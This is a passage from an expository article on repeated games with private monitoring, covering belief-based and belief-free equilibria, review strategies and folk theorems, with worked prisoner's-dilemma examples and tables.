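Mailath and Morris later showed that every strict public equilibrium with bounded recall survives a small enough move from public to private signals. They also proved a partial converse, which applies when an early signal can affect behaviour indefinitely, the strategy has a finite number of states such as "cooperating" and "punishing", and some private signals are more revealing than others. Under these conditions, some run of signals leaves a player in one state while he is almost certain that all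 the others are in another. He then does better to act on that belief than to follow the strategy, so the strategy is no longer an equilibrium.

However, forgetting the past can greatly reduce what players achieve. Mailath and Morris cite work by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota in which bounded recall has this effect in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma with public signals, if the players must always act alike.

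Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, show that even when signals are private, patient players can get close to any feasible payoffs above their minimax levels if the signals are both very accurate and highly correlated. They describe an earlier proof by Mailath and Morris as "fundamentally flawed" and replace it.

In one of Mailath and Olszewski's constructions, players use every T-th period to announce whether their agreement still stands. In the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate in that period if it does and defect if it has broken down. A punishment can then continue indefinitely without anyone having to remember more than T periods. Mailath and Olszewski point out that no such result can hold when signals are independent.

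### Starting with some doubt

The remaining way to restore the threat is to give players a reason to believe a bad signal. A player ignores the signal "defected" because he is certain that the other meant to cooperate. If the other sometimes defects on purpose at the start, the signal becomes evidence that he did.

In the two-period game, suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.58 and defects otherwise, then plays G only if he cooperated and saw "cooperated". With independent signals that are 95 per cent accurate, a cooperator who sees "defected" is now 93 per cent sure that the other player defected, so he plays B. Both first-period actions earn the same at this probability, and the plan is an equilibrium. But each player gets only about 2.71, less than the 3 he would get if both defected and then played G. To be worthwhile, the plan has to work with much less deliberate defection.

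A longer game makes this possible. Tadashi Sekiguchi proved the first such result in 1997, for players with independent signals. Sekiguchi (2000) explains in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* that each player randomises only once, before play begins, between the grim trigger and permanent defection. The probabilities make the other player indifferent between the two plans.

In the running example with an error rate of 1 per cent and a discount factor of 0.4, each player chooses the grim trigger with probability 0.775. The same number is the threshold for later decisions, when a player prefers to keep cooperating only if he thinks the chance that the other is still cooperating is above 0.775.

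Suppose a player cooperates in the first period and sees the signal "defected". Before the signal, the probability that the other player was a permanent defector was 0.225. The signal reports defection correctly 99 per cent of the time, so the probability that the other player defected and the signal was right is 0.225 × 0.99, or about 0.223. The probability that the other player cooperated and the signal was wrong is 0.775 × 0.01, or about 0.008. By Bayes' rule, the other player is a permanent defector with probability 0.223/0.231, or about 97 per cent, so the first player starts to defect.

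The table gives his belief after other histories, assuming that he has cooperated so far. Bhaskar and Obara give the formulas for these updates.

| What he has seen | Chance that the other will cooperate next | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.775 | Either plan is equally good |
| "Cooperated" once | 0.987 | Cooperates |
| "Cooperated" many times | 0.990 | Cooperates |
| "Defected" in the first period | 0.033 | Defects |
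| "Defected" after many "cooperated" signals | 0.49 | Defects |

The last row has a different explanation. After a long run of good signals, the other player is almost certainly not a permanent defector, but he may have received a false bad signal in the previous period and started to punish. The probability of this is about 1 per cent, the same as the probability that the new bad signal is wrong. The player who sees the new signal therefore puts the chance that the other is still cooperating at about half, and defects because this is below the threshold.

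Punishment therefore happens, sometimes because of a false alarm. At a discount factor of 0.4, each player's equilibrium payoff is about 0.70, compared with 1 for permanent cooperation. Most of the loss comes from deliberate defection at the start. As errors become rarer and the discount factor approaches g/(1+g), here 1/3, the players need to defect less at the start, and their payoff approaches 1.

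### When players are more patient

More patience makes this equilibrium harder to sustain, because a patient player loses more if he ends a good relationship by mistake. When he sees a bad signal after a long run of good ones, he may prefer to keep cooperating, even if the other player is only about 50 per cent likely to still be cooperating. In the running example with 1 per cent errors, the equilibrium fails once the discount factor exceeds about 0.51.

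Sekiguchi deals with this using a device that Glenn Ellison developed in another setting, as do Bhaskar and Obara. The players treat their relationship as several separate games and play them in turn. With ten games, they play the first in periods 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the second in periods 2, 12, 22. In each game they ignore what happened in the others.

Ten periods now pass between one round of a game and the next. If the players' discount factor is 0.9, the discount factor within each game is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so they act as if they were much less patient than they are. As a result, each player starts with the grim trigger about 96 per cent of the time and gets a payoff of about 0.94, which is close to that of full cooperation.

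Bhaskar and Obara also offer a simpler method for when both players can see the same random event, such as a public lottery. The event need not reveal anything about past behavior. In each period it determines whether the players continue the current game or start a new one, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor. They can then get close to full cooperation at any discount factor above g/(1+g), as long as the signals are accurate enough. If g is at least as large as l, as in the running example, or if the players' errors are positively correlated, they can also get close to any other feasible payoffs that give each player more than 0, provided the discount factor is also above l/(1+l).

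### Why the method is hard to extend

Sekiguchi's method stays manageable because each player follows one of only two plans, so each needs to track just one number, the probability that the other is still cooperating.

With more players, this is no longer enough. In one of Sekiguchi's examples, at least three traders stand in a circle, and each receives goods from the next and judges their quality privately. When a trader stops making an effort, only the one who receives his goods can notice. The recipient then stops making an effort too, and so on round the circle, until the trader who supplies the original cheat also stops.

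With n traders and no errors, a cheat receives good deliveries for n − 1 periods before the collapse travels round the circle to him. The grim trigger therefore deters him only if δⁿ⁻¹ is at least g/(1+g). In the running example, three traders need a discount factor of at least 0.58, and ten traders need about 0.89. Sekiguchi showed that his mixed plan supports near-full cooperation if the discount factor is just above this threshold and errors are rare. But each trader must now estimate how far round the circle any collapse has spread.

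Bhaskar and Obara extended the method to groups in which everyone gets a signal about everyone else. With three or more players, they needed an extra assumption so that a single bad signal makes a player doubtful enough to start punishing.

More flexible strategies create a bigger problem. If a player forgives some bad signals or punishes for a limited time, his opponent has to work out where he is in his plan, which can depend on everything he has seen and done. With two actions and two signals, a player can have four combinations of action and signal in each period, and so more than a million possible histories after ten periods. In *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2008) observes that these inferences become complicated even when the strategies are fairly simple. Earlier work that tracked beliefs therefore mostly studied special examples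 or relied on computers.

Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, made the computational approach more systematic. They found a test, for any strategies with a finite number of states, of whether some way of drawing the players' starting states makes the strategies an equilibrium. The test helps economists check proposed strategies, but they still have to come up with the strategies themselves.

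Equilibria that depend on randomisation also raise the question of why anyone would randomise in exactly the required way. Mailath and Morris discuss related work by Bhaskar and van Damme, who approximated trigger strategies by having players randomise. Some of these equilibria require a player to randomise differently in situations where his payoffs are the same, which Mailath and Morris consider arguably implausible. Such strategies often do not survive when each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only he can see. Sekiguchi suggests that his equilibrium may be easier to play than those in which people randomise in almost every period, because it requires them to randomise only once.

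## Belief-free equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma

In Sekiguchi's equilibrium, players randomise only once, but afterwards each has to keep estimating whether the other is still cooperating. In a belief-free equilibrium, players randomise repeatedly but don't need to make such estimates, because each player's plan for the rest of the game is a best reply whatever the other has observed so far. A player would have no reason to change his plan even if he could see the other's records.

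*The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Piccione, 2002) uses such an equilibrium to prove a "partial folk theorem" for almost perfect monitoring. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) uses much simpler strategies to prove that patient players with accurate enough private signals can reach any feasible payoffs above their minimax levels, even if the signals are independent.

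### Two states and a weighted coin

In the simple version, each player is in one of two states. In the Good state he cooperates, and in the Bad state he defects. If he is in Good and sees the signal "defected", he moves to Bad with probability p. If he is in Bad and sees "cooperated", he moves to Good with probability q. Otherwise he stays in his current state.

In one belief-free equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates until he sees a signal suggesting that his opponent defected. He then randomizes privately between cooperating and defecting, and usually cooperates again.

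Each player chooses p and q so that the other is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Wolitzky first works this out for signals that are never wrong. A player whose rival is in Good then gets 1 per period if he cooperates, and one whose rival is in Bad gets 0 per period if he defects. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, defecting against a Good rival earns a player an extra 0.5 today. If the rival moves to Bad, the player loses 1 in every later period, a loss worth 9 today. A 1 in 18 chance of losing 9 cancels a gain of 0.5, so p is 1/18, or about 0.056.

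The same reasoning gives q. Cooperating with a rival in Bad lowers today's payoff by l = 0.5, and a 1 in 18 chance of bringing him back to Good offsets this loss.

### The four equations

Errors change the numbers but not the method. Write V(Good) for a player's expected payoff when his rival is in Good, and V(Bad) for his payoff when the rival is in Bad. Let Δ be the difference between them. With an error rate of ε, indifference requires four equations:

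V(Good) = (1−δ) + δ[V(Good) − εpΔ]

V(Good) = (1−δ)(1+g) + δ[V(Good) − (1−ε)pΔ]

V(Bad) = δ[V(Bad) + εqΔ]

V(Bad) = −(1−δ)l + δ[V(Bad) + (1−ε)qΔ]

The first equation is for a player who cooperates with a Good rival. He gets 1 today, but with probability ε the rival mistakenly sees "defected" and then moves to Bad with probability p. The second is for a player who defects against a Good rival. He gets 1+g, and the rival sees "defected" with probability 1−ε. The third and fourth equations are for defecting and cooperating when the rival is in Bad.

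Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

(1−δ)g = δ(1−2ε)pΔ.

The left side is the gain from defecting today and the right side is the expected loss later. The first equation also says that (1−δ)(1−V(Good)) equals δεpΔ. Dividing one by the other removes δ, p and Δ, and the same steps work for the other pair. The solution is

V(Good) = 1 − εg/(1−2ε)

V(Bad) = εl/(1−2ε)

p = (1−δ)g / (δ[1−2ε−ε(g+l)]).

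The formula for q is the same as for p, with l in place of g in the numerator. In the running example g and l are equal, so p and q are too. The table gives the values at a discount factor of 0.9.

| Error rate ε | V(Good) | V(Bad) | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.079 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.556 |

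With a 5 per cent error rate, a defection raises the chance that a Good rival turns Bad from 0.3 per cent to 6.2 per cent, an increase of 5.9 percentage points. A rival in Bad lowers the player's payoff by 0.944 per period on average, a loss worth about 8.5 today. The expected loss from defecting is therefore 5.9 per cent of 8.5, or about 0.5, which equals the gain from defecting.

Each equation depends on the rival's error rate but not on how his signal relates to the player's own, so the same p and q work whether the signals are independent or almost public. The grim trigger, by contrast, fails for independent signals unless players begin by randomising.

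The equilibrium requires some chance of returning to cooperation. If q were 0, cooperating with a rival in Bad would bring only a loss. A player who was indifferent between cooperating and defecting when sure that his rival was in Good would then defect if he suspected at all that the rival had moved to Bad. In *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, Compte (2002) studied equilibria in which players who start to defect never cooperate again, and found that very patient players get little more than their minimax payoffs.

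### What the noise costs

The table shows that players have to react more strongly to less reliable signals. With more errors, a defection affects the rival's signal less, and a Good rival differs less from a Bad one. Each bad signal must therefore carry a larger risk of punishment.

In the running example, Δ is (1−3ε)/(1−2ε), which falls to 0 when ε reaches 1/3. V(Good) and V(Bad) are then both 0.5, so a player is indifferent to his rival's state and no threat can influence him. The construction fails at this point even though the signals are still right two times out of three.

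It fails a little earlier for players who are less than perfectly patient, because p cannot be more than 1. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, give a general condition, which in the running example becomes

δ ≥ 1/(3−6ε).

Without errors, the minimum discount factor is 1/3, the same as for the grim trigger. It rises to 0.37 at an error rate of 5 per cent, 0.56 at 20 per cent and 0.83 at 30 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.9, the strategy stops working at an error rate of about 31 per cent.

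Neither V(Good) nor V(Bad) depends on the discount factor. At an error rate of 5 per cent, players lose 0.028 whether δ is 0.9 or 0.999. V(Good) has the same formula as the best payoff for the two partners in a shop who share one noisy signal, if a good signal has probability 1−ε after cooperation and ε after defection. More patient players do no better, for the same reason as in the shop.

Suppose both players start in Good with a 5 per cent error rate and δ = 0.9. They cooperate for about 153 periods on average before a false alarm moves one of them to Bad. For the next nine periods or so, one cooperates while the other defects. They then end up in the same state again, which in the running example is equally likely to be Good or Bad. If it is Bad, they both stay there for another 153 periods on average. In the long run, each player cooperates in only half of all periods.

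The players still value the arrangement at 0.972, because a player with δ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything after 153 periods. If δ is 0.99, p falls to about 0.006, and the first breakdown comes after about 1,700 periods on average. The players care more about the distant future, but the breakdown comes proportionally later.

Kandori explains why belief-free equilibria cannot avoid this loss. Each player's payoff depends only on his rival's state, so when one player is punished, the other gains nothing. In the shop with separate records, by contrast, most of the value stayed in the partnership.

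Each player's loss depends on how well a bad signal distinguishes cheating from bad luck. If the signal "defected" is L times as likely after defection as after cooperation, each player loses g/(L−1). With g = 0.5, an error rate of 5 per cent gives L = 19 and a loss of about 0.028, while an error rate of 20 per cent gives L = 4 and a loss of about 0.167. Iwasaki and colleagues describe Ely and Välimäki's strategy as giving the highest average payoff of any belief-free equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

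Players who meet in several markets at once may do better. Iwasaki and colleagues designed a strategy for this case in which a player who is punishing his rival defects in some markets and cooperates in the others. How likely he is to start or stop punishing depends on the pattern of signals across all the markets. They found that the payoff per market exceeds that of the single-market strategy once there are enough markets. In the running example, with 5 per cent errors and δ = 0.9, two markets are not enough, since their formula gives about 0.931 per market, compared with 0.972 in a single market.

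Players can also remove the loss by judging each other over long blocks of periods. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, used this approach to prove a folk theorem for independent signals of any accuracy.

### Unequal payoffs and other games

Under the two-state strategy, a player's payoff depends only on the state in which his rival starts. The players can therefore reach any pair of payoffs between V(Bad) and V(Good), including unequal ones, by choosing their starting states at random. When errors are rare, this covers nearly every pair between 0 and 1.

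Some feasible payoffs give one player more than 1, which requires that player to be free to defect in certain periods without consequences. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski, 2007) shows how to do this in a version of the game with g = l = 1. Player 1 defects freely in nearly half of the periods, while player 2 is meant to cooperate throughout.

It is hard to give player 2 a reason to cooperate in player 1's free periods, because player 1 defects in those periods whatever he has seen and can respond to player 2's past behaviour only in the remaining ones. If exactly half of the periods are free, slightly too few remain, and some of the required punishment probabilities add up to more than 1. Olszewski solves this by making m of every 2m+1 periods free. When m is large, the share of free periods is close to one half, and the payoffs are close to those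 where player 1 gets the most he can while player 2 still receives his minimax.

In 2005 Ely, Hörner and Olszewski worked out which payoffs belief-free equilibria can reach in general two-player games. Their analysis starts from the set of actions that are optimal for each player in a given period, which in a belief-free equilibrium cannot depend on what anyone has seen. The two players' sets together are called the regime for that period.

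A regime sets an upper and a lower limit on each player's payoff. Suppose cooperating and defecting are both optimal for player 1 today. His total payoff is then the same either way, so it can be calculated as if he chose the action with the lower payoff today. Today's play can therefore give him at most the payoff of his worst optimal action when player 2 treats him as well as the regime allows. It must also give him at least the payoff of his best action when player 2 treats him as badly as the regime allows. Over the whole game, each player's payoff must lie between the average of his lower limits and the average of his upper limits.

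In the running example, if both actions are optimal for both players, the lower and upper limits on each player's payoff are 0 and 1. If the players instead spend a fraction λ of their time in a regime where player 1 always defects and both actions remain optimal for player 2, then with almost perfect signals player 1's upper limit rises to 1 + 0.5λ and player 2's falls to 1 − 1.5λ. At λ = 0.4 these limits are 1.2 and 0.4, the same payoffs as in the earlier example with perfect monitoring. At λ = 2/3 player 2's upper limit is 0. By changing λ and swapping roles, the players can get close to every payoff pair in the folk theorem.

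Belief-free equilibria do not work as neatly in most other games. Olszewski gives the example of the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different places.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses O |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses O** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each player can guarantee himself his minimax payoff of 2/3. A folk theorem would therefore include payoffs of 1.3 for player 1 and 0.7 for player 2, which are feasible. No belief-free equilibrium gives these payoffs, however accurate the signals are. Belief-free equilibrium payoffs are all averages of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3), the payoffs of the game's three one-shot equilibria. The players could therefore get the same payoffs by playing one-shot equilibria according to a timetable.

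Ely, Hörner and Olszewski concluded that belief-free equilibria support a large set of payoffs but give a folk theorem in few games other than the prisoner's dilemma, even when monitoring is almost perfect. The known constructions are much more complicated with more than two players.

### Acting on a signal known to be false

Suppose both players start in Good, the signals are independent, and player 1 sees "defected" after the first period. As in the two-period game, he knows that the signal is wrong, but under the strategy he still responds to it by starting to defect with probability p.

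The player is indifferent, so he neither gains nor loses by responding to his signal. Because he responds to it, the strategy avoids Matsushima's earlier result, which assumed that players ignore irrelevant information. The equilibrium requires him to defect with a probability of exactly 0.065 after a bad signal and never after a good one, although his own payoffs are the same in both cases.

One defence of the strategy is that all mixed strategies require people to randomise when they are indifferent, and game theorists have a standard way to make sense of this. John Harsanyi suggested that each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons, such as his mood that day. Each player then does what he prefers, but to others he seems to randomise. If a mixed equilibrium is the limit of such behaviour as the variations shrink to zero, theorists say it can be purified.

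Belief-free equilibria are hard to purify in this way, because a player whose mood decides what he does no longer responds to what his rival did. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris examined the problem in 2008 for strategies like Ely and Välimäki's, in which players look back only one period. According to Kandori's summary of their results, strategies with unlimited memory can purify these equilibria under perfect monitoring, but strategies that look back one period cannot. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris conjectured that every strategy with limited memory fails, and that the same is true under private monitoring.

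If they are right, the equilibrium can survive small payoff shocks, but only if players behave in much more complicated ways. That would weaken the equilibrium's main attraction, which is that players can ignore almost everything that has happened. Wolitzky calls the issue subtle and "not fully understood".

In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) cites a more pessimistic result by Marcin Pęski. Under Pęski's assumptions, which include payoff shocks, limited memory and a rich set of private signals, players play a one-shot equilibrium in every period, so in the prisoner's dilemma they always defect.

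### Invasion by defectors

Heller's own objection is about what happens when people in a large population experiment with other strategies. They meet in pairs to play the repeated game and gradually copy the strategies that earn more. At first everyone uses the two-state strategy and starts in Good. Then a few people begin to defect in every period.

With 5 per cent errors and δ = 0.9, the payoffs are as follows.

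| Player's strategy | Against the two-state strategy | Against permanent defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-state strategy** | 0.972 | −0.32 |
| **Permanent defection** | 0.972 | 0 |

The defectors do just as well as everyone else against the two-state strategy, because it makes its opponents indifferent between all plans. They do better than everyone else against defectors, because they never cooperate with someone who is defecting. So they earn more on average, and their share of the population grows until everyone defects.

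Heller shows that in any symmetric game, a belief-free equilibrium can resist every such invasion only if the players always play a one-shot equilibrium, regardless of what they have seen. He then applies a much weaker test, which an equilibrium fails only if a series of successful invasions can end at a strategy that no small group can displace. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only belief-free equilibrium that passes. Heller also sketches a similar argument against equilibria in which players judge each other over blocks of periods.

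Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria, in which players do track beliefs, fail the same test. Players begin by randomising between the grim trigger and permanent defection, so permanent defection is again a best reply that invaders can use.

Heller's argument depends on a population whose members experiment and copy successful strategies. It fits traders who meet many partners better than two governments, which are not drawn from a large group playing the same game. Even so, a government that is indifferent between honouring an agreement and secretly breaking it has little reason to resist small pressures to break it.

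Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi found, however, that outside special cases, only belief-free equilibria withstand small changes in the monitoring. Combining their result with his own, Heller suggests that permanent defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that withstands both kinds of change. When he wrote, it was an open question whether some new kind of strategy could sustain stable cooperation with independent signals and no communication.

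### Not knowing the exact discount factor

The formula for p contains the discount factor δ, so both players need to know it exactly. In the running example with 5 per cent errors, p is 0.065 if δ is 0.9. If the players use this p and q but δ is really 0.91, each does best to cooperate in every period, whatever he has seen, so neither wants to carry out the punishments. If δ is really 0.89, each does best to defect in every period.

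Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, asked which equilibria survive without this precision. They define a Blackwell equilibrium as one whose strategies are optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. The name comes from David Blackwell, who introduced the idea for decisions by a single person. The concept suits players who may not know how long their relationship will last. It also suits countries and firms, whose members differ in patience but can all support a Blackwell equilibrium if they are patient enough.

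Under perfect monitoring, the Blackwell requirement rules out little in the prisoner's dilemma. A player facing grim trigger strictly prefers to cooperate at any δ above the threshold, so he doesn't need to know δ exactly. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that under private monitoring, if signals are independent and every signal is possible after every action, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is permanent defection.

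The proof builds on Matsushima's argument. With independent signals, any equilibrium other than permanent defection must at some point make a player indifferent between plans that begin with different actions. The difference in value between two such plans is a sum of terms, each multiplied by a power of δ. The sum can be zero at one value of δ by coincidence, but it can be zero over a whole range of values only if every term is zero, including the first, which is the difference in today's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff today, so the first term is never zero.

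This result covers belief-based equilibria as well as belief-free ones, since Sekiguchi's players must also be indifferent at the start. But it applies only to the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. In Cavounidis and colleagues' example of the hawk-dove game, where two players can fight or yield, patient players sustain cooperation in every other period. That game has a one-shot equilibrium in which players are indifferent between today's actions, so they can base their choices on their signals without knowing δ exactly.

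Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge that exact independence is also a special case. They leave open what happens when players have small private payoff shocks, which might replace deliberate randomising.

### Strict incentives from related signals

Kandori's weakly belief-free equilibria keep much of the simplicity of belief-free equilibria without making players indifferent. A player has to estimate what signal the other has just received, but his plan is optimal whatever the other saw and did in earlier periods.

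In Kandori's example, g is 1/2 and l is 1/6, and each player's signal is either good or bad. If both cooperate, the signals are never both bad, and the other three combinations are equally likely. If only one player defects, half of the time he gets a good signal and the other player gets a bad one. If both defect, at least one signal is always bad.

The strategy is to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one, without randomising. When player 1 cheats, player 2 probably gets a bad signal and player 1 a good one. In the next period player 2 therefore defects while player 1 cooperates, which punishes player 1 and compensates player 2. After that, the roles tend to alternate. Because each punishment benefits the other player, less value is lost.

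The strategy is an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.99. At δ = 0.99 it gives each player about 0.64, or about 1.27 together. Kandori calculates that no belief-free equilibrium of this game can give them more than 8/7 together, or about 1.14.

The players always strictly prefer to follow the strategy, so it remains an equilibrium after small changes in payoffs, signals or the discount factor. Kandori also shows that a small group using a different strategy cannot invade. But the preference can be slight. At δ = 0.99, a player who has just received a good signal after mutual cooperation gains less than a thousandth of one period's cooperative payoff by cooperating again, so even a small payoff shock could change his choice.

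Kandori's strategy also requires the two players' signals to be correlated. A player who gets a bad signal after mutual cooperation knows that the other player got a good one and will cooperate, so he has a reason to act on his signal. If the signals were independent, he would have no such reason, and the strategy would fail.

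## How far patience can make up for poor information

Under the two-state strategy, players react to each signal as it arrives, and they lose the same amount to false alarms however patient they are. Patient players can do better by waiting for more evidence before they judge each other.

### Waiting before judging

The two partners in the shop have a bad month with probability 0.1 if both work and 0.5 if one slacks. If they judge every month separately, each loses at least 0.125 per month to mistaken punishment.

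Suppose instead that they keep the ledger closed for two months and punish only if both months turn out to be bad. This happens 1 per cent of the time if both work, and 5 per cent of the time if one of them slacks in one of the months. Slacking once gains 0.5 and raises the chance of punishment by 4 percentage points, so the punishment must take away at least 12.5 months of cooperation to deter it. Partners who both work are still punished 1 per cent of the time, so each loses 0.125 on average. They now lose this only once every two months, so each gets about 0.94 per month instead of 0.875.

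Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that patient partners can gain in this way when their information arrives late and in batches. The partners must not see the ledger before then. If they learn after the first month that takings were good, they know they will escape punishment, and both slack in the second.

When signals are private and independent, nobody has to hide the evidence about a player's conduct from him. The other player holds that evidence, and he cannot infer what it contains from anything he observes himself.

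### Review strategies

A review strategy applies this idea over long blocks of periods. Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, traces it to Roy Radner's 1985 work. Each player chooses one action at the start of a block, keeps to it, and counts the signals that suggest cheating. If the count reaches a cutoff, he is more likely to punish the other player in the next block.

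*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) gives an example in which a player receives one signal a day for a year. The signal is good with probability 0.6 if the other player cooperates and 0.3 if he defects. One day's signal is weak evidence, but over 365 days a cooperator produces about 219 good signals and a defector about 110. With a cutoff halfway between these totals, the chance of mistaking one for the other is less than one in ten million.

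A cutoff halfway between the signal counts expected from an honest player and a constant defector would not stop someone who cheats only occasionally. In the running example, with an error rate of 30 per cent and reviews of 100 periods, an honest player produces about 30 "defected" signals and a constant defector about 70. If 50 signals are enough to fail the review, a player can cheat in 20 periods, gain 10 and still pass more than 99 per cent of the time.

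The cutoff must therefore be close enough to 30 for a single act of cheating to matter. With a cutoff of 38, an honest player fails 5.3 per cent of his reviews. The players set the punishment for failing at about 53 periods of cooperation, which makes constant cooperation and constant defection equally good. Cheating once raises the chance of failure by just under 1 percentage point, so the expected loss slightly exceeds the gain of 0.5. Cheating in only some periods is never better than always cooperating or always cheating.

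The table shows what very patient players get when the error rate is 30 per cent. Each row uses the highest cutoff that still deters a single act of cheating.

| Periods per review | "Defected" signals needed to fail | Chance that an honest player fails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 0.625 |
| 10 | 4 | 35% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 38 | 5.3% | 0.972 |
| 1,000 | 332 | 1.5% | 0.992 |

The first row shows the two-state strategy. The loss is still g/(L−1), but L is now the probability that a constant defector fails a whole review divided by the probability that a constant cooperator does. With reviews of 100 periods, players whose signals are wrong 30 per cent of the time do as well as players whose signals are wrong 5 per cent of the time and who judge every period separately.

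Long reviews require a lot of patience. A player can cheat at the start of a review and face the consequences only at the end, so he must value payoffs at both times almost equally. At δ = 0.9999, reviews of 100 periods work, and about one failed review in 180 leads to a punishment, which lasts a very long time.

Matsushima built his 2004 folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma on such reviews. At the start of each block, both constant cooperation and constant defection are optimal whatever has happened before, as in a belief-free equilibrium. Within a block, the players' signals are independent, so a player's own signals don't help him learn the count against him. If he learned after 80 periods that the count stood at 15, he would defect for the remaining 20, because it could no longer reach 38. He would also defect if he learned that it had already reached 38.

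### When a player can guess his score

Two firms in the same market often see related signals. In a recession both lose sales, so a firm with poor sales can guess that its rival's sales are poor too and that the rival will blame it. As Matsushima points out, an honest firm that expects to fail its review has no reason to keep its price up for the rest of the block.

He found a way round this when the two firms' signals are related only through a market-wide shock. Each firm counts an event that is equally likely whatever the state of the market, but more likely if its rival cheats. Suppose sales can be low, middling or high. In booms and recessions alike, middling sales occur 30 per cent of the time if the rival charges the cartel price and 50 per cent of the time if it undercuts. A firm that counts only months with middling sales will then judge its rival fairly, and the rival cannot infer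 the count from its own sales.

Real sales figures are unlikely to be this neat, but a firm can get the same effect by giving different weights to different sales levels. Matsushima shows that suitable weights almost always exist if there are enough possible signals relative to the number of market states and the number of actions the rival can take. He concludes, contrary to Stigler, that two sufficiently patient firms can maintain the full cartel price without communicating, even though each could secretly undercut the other.

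Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, extended review strategies to more than two players. A larger group has to agree on whom to reward and whom to punish, so Yamamoto's players use some blocks to send messages through their actions. They may read a message differently, so they use further blocks to agree on what it was. With independent signals of any accuracy, these strategies give a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players.

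Signals are unlikely to be exactly independent in practice. Yamamoto shows that the same payoffs are still possible if signals are nearly independent, because a player then learns very little about how his review is going.

### A folk theorem for almost any signals

Outside the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria often fall short of the folk theorem even when signals are very accurate. In 2006, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved the folk theorem for almost perfect monitoring by using other equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, for example, their theorem covers the payoffs of 1.3 and 0.7 that no belief-free equilibrium can reach. Players in their equilibria also divide the game into blocks and have two optimal plans at the start of each. But inside a block, a player's best action depends on what the other has seen, which the player can infer because signals are almost always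 right.

That left the case of signals that are neither accurate nor independent. Kandori had called it "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, gave an answer for any number of players, and he published a version for two players in 2022. Players need neither cheap talk nor a public lottery. The 2011 theorem makes three assumptions:

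- The feasible payoffs above the players' minimax levels have full dimension. With two players, they must fill an area, not just a line.
- Each player can receive enough different signals. For two players with two actions each, the proof needs at least six.
- The probabilities of the signals are generic, which excludes only exceptional cases such as two actions that happen to produce identical signals.

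A firm's monthly sales can easily take six values, but the running example has only two signals, so the theorem does not cover it. Matsushima's result covers it if the signals are independent.

Sugaya replaced each period of Hörner and Olszewski's blocks with a long review. In the two-player case, each player begins a block by choosing between a plan that is generous to the other player and one that is harsh. The players first tell each other which plan they have chosen, then go through several rounds of reviews, and finally report what they saw.

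The players have to communicate through their actions. A player might cooperate for many periods to announce the generous plan, or defect for as long to announce the harsh one. The other player reads the message from his own noisy signals and may get it wrong. Sugaya designed the exchange so that a player who later realises he misread a message is almost certain that the other has noticed a possible mistake. The other player then adjusts future rewards so that the first loses nothing by acting on what he read.

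The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists for all discount factors close enough to 1, but not how close they must be. It also offers little practical guidance on how to cooperate. The supplement with the general proof has 38 sections, and it is hard to imagine two firms reaching this equilibrium without discussing it.

### How much patience a given signal requires

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what is impossible at a given discount factor. They prove that in any Nash equilibrium, and for any way in which a player might deviate,

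deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

All three quantities are averages over the whole game, discounted in the same way as payoffs. The deviation gain is what the player would add to his immediate payoffs by deviating. The payoff variance measures how much his payoff varies from period to period when everyone follows the equilibrium. If both players always cooperated, the variance would be 0 and the inequality would fail. When every signal can occur by chance, players can deter cheating only if they sometimes punish.

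Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. Write p(y) for the probability of signal y if the player does what he is supposed to do, and q(y) for its probability if he deviates. Detectability is the chi-squared divergence between the two,

Σ p(y) × [(p(y) − q(y))/p(y)]²,

where the sum runs over all possible signals. It is large if the deviation makes some signals much more or much less likely than before.

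In the running example with independent signals, cheating changes the probability of each of the rival's two signals by 1−2ε. Detectability is therefore

(1−2ε)²/(1−ε) + (1−2ε)²/ε = (1−2ε)²/(ε(1−ε)).

This is about 17 at an error rate of 5 per cent and about 0.0016 at 49 per cent.

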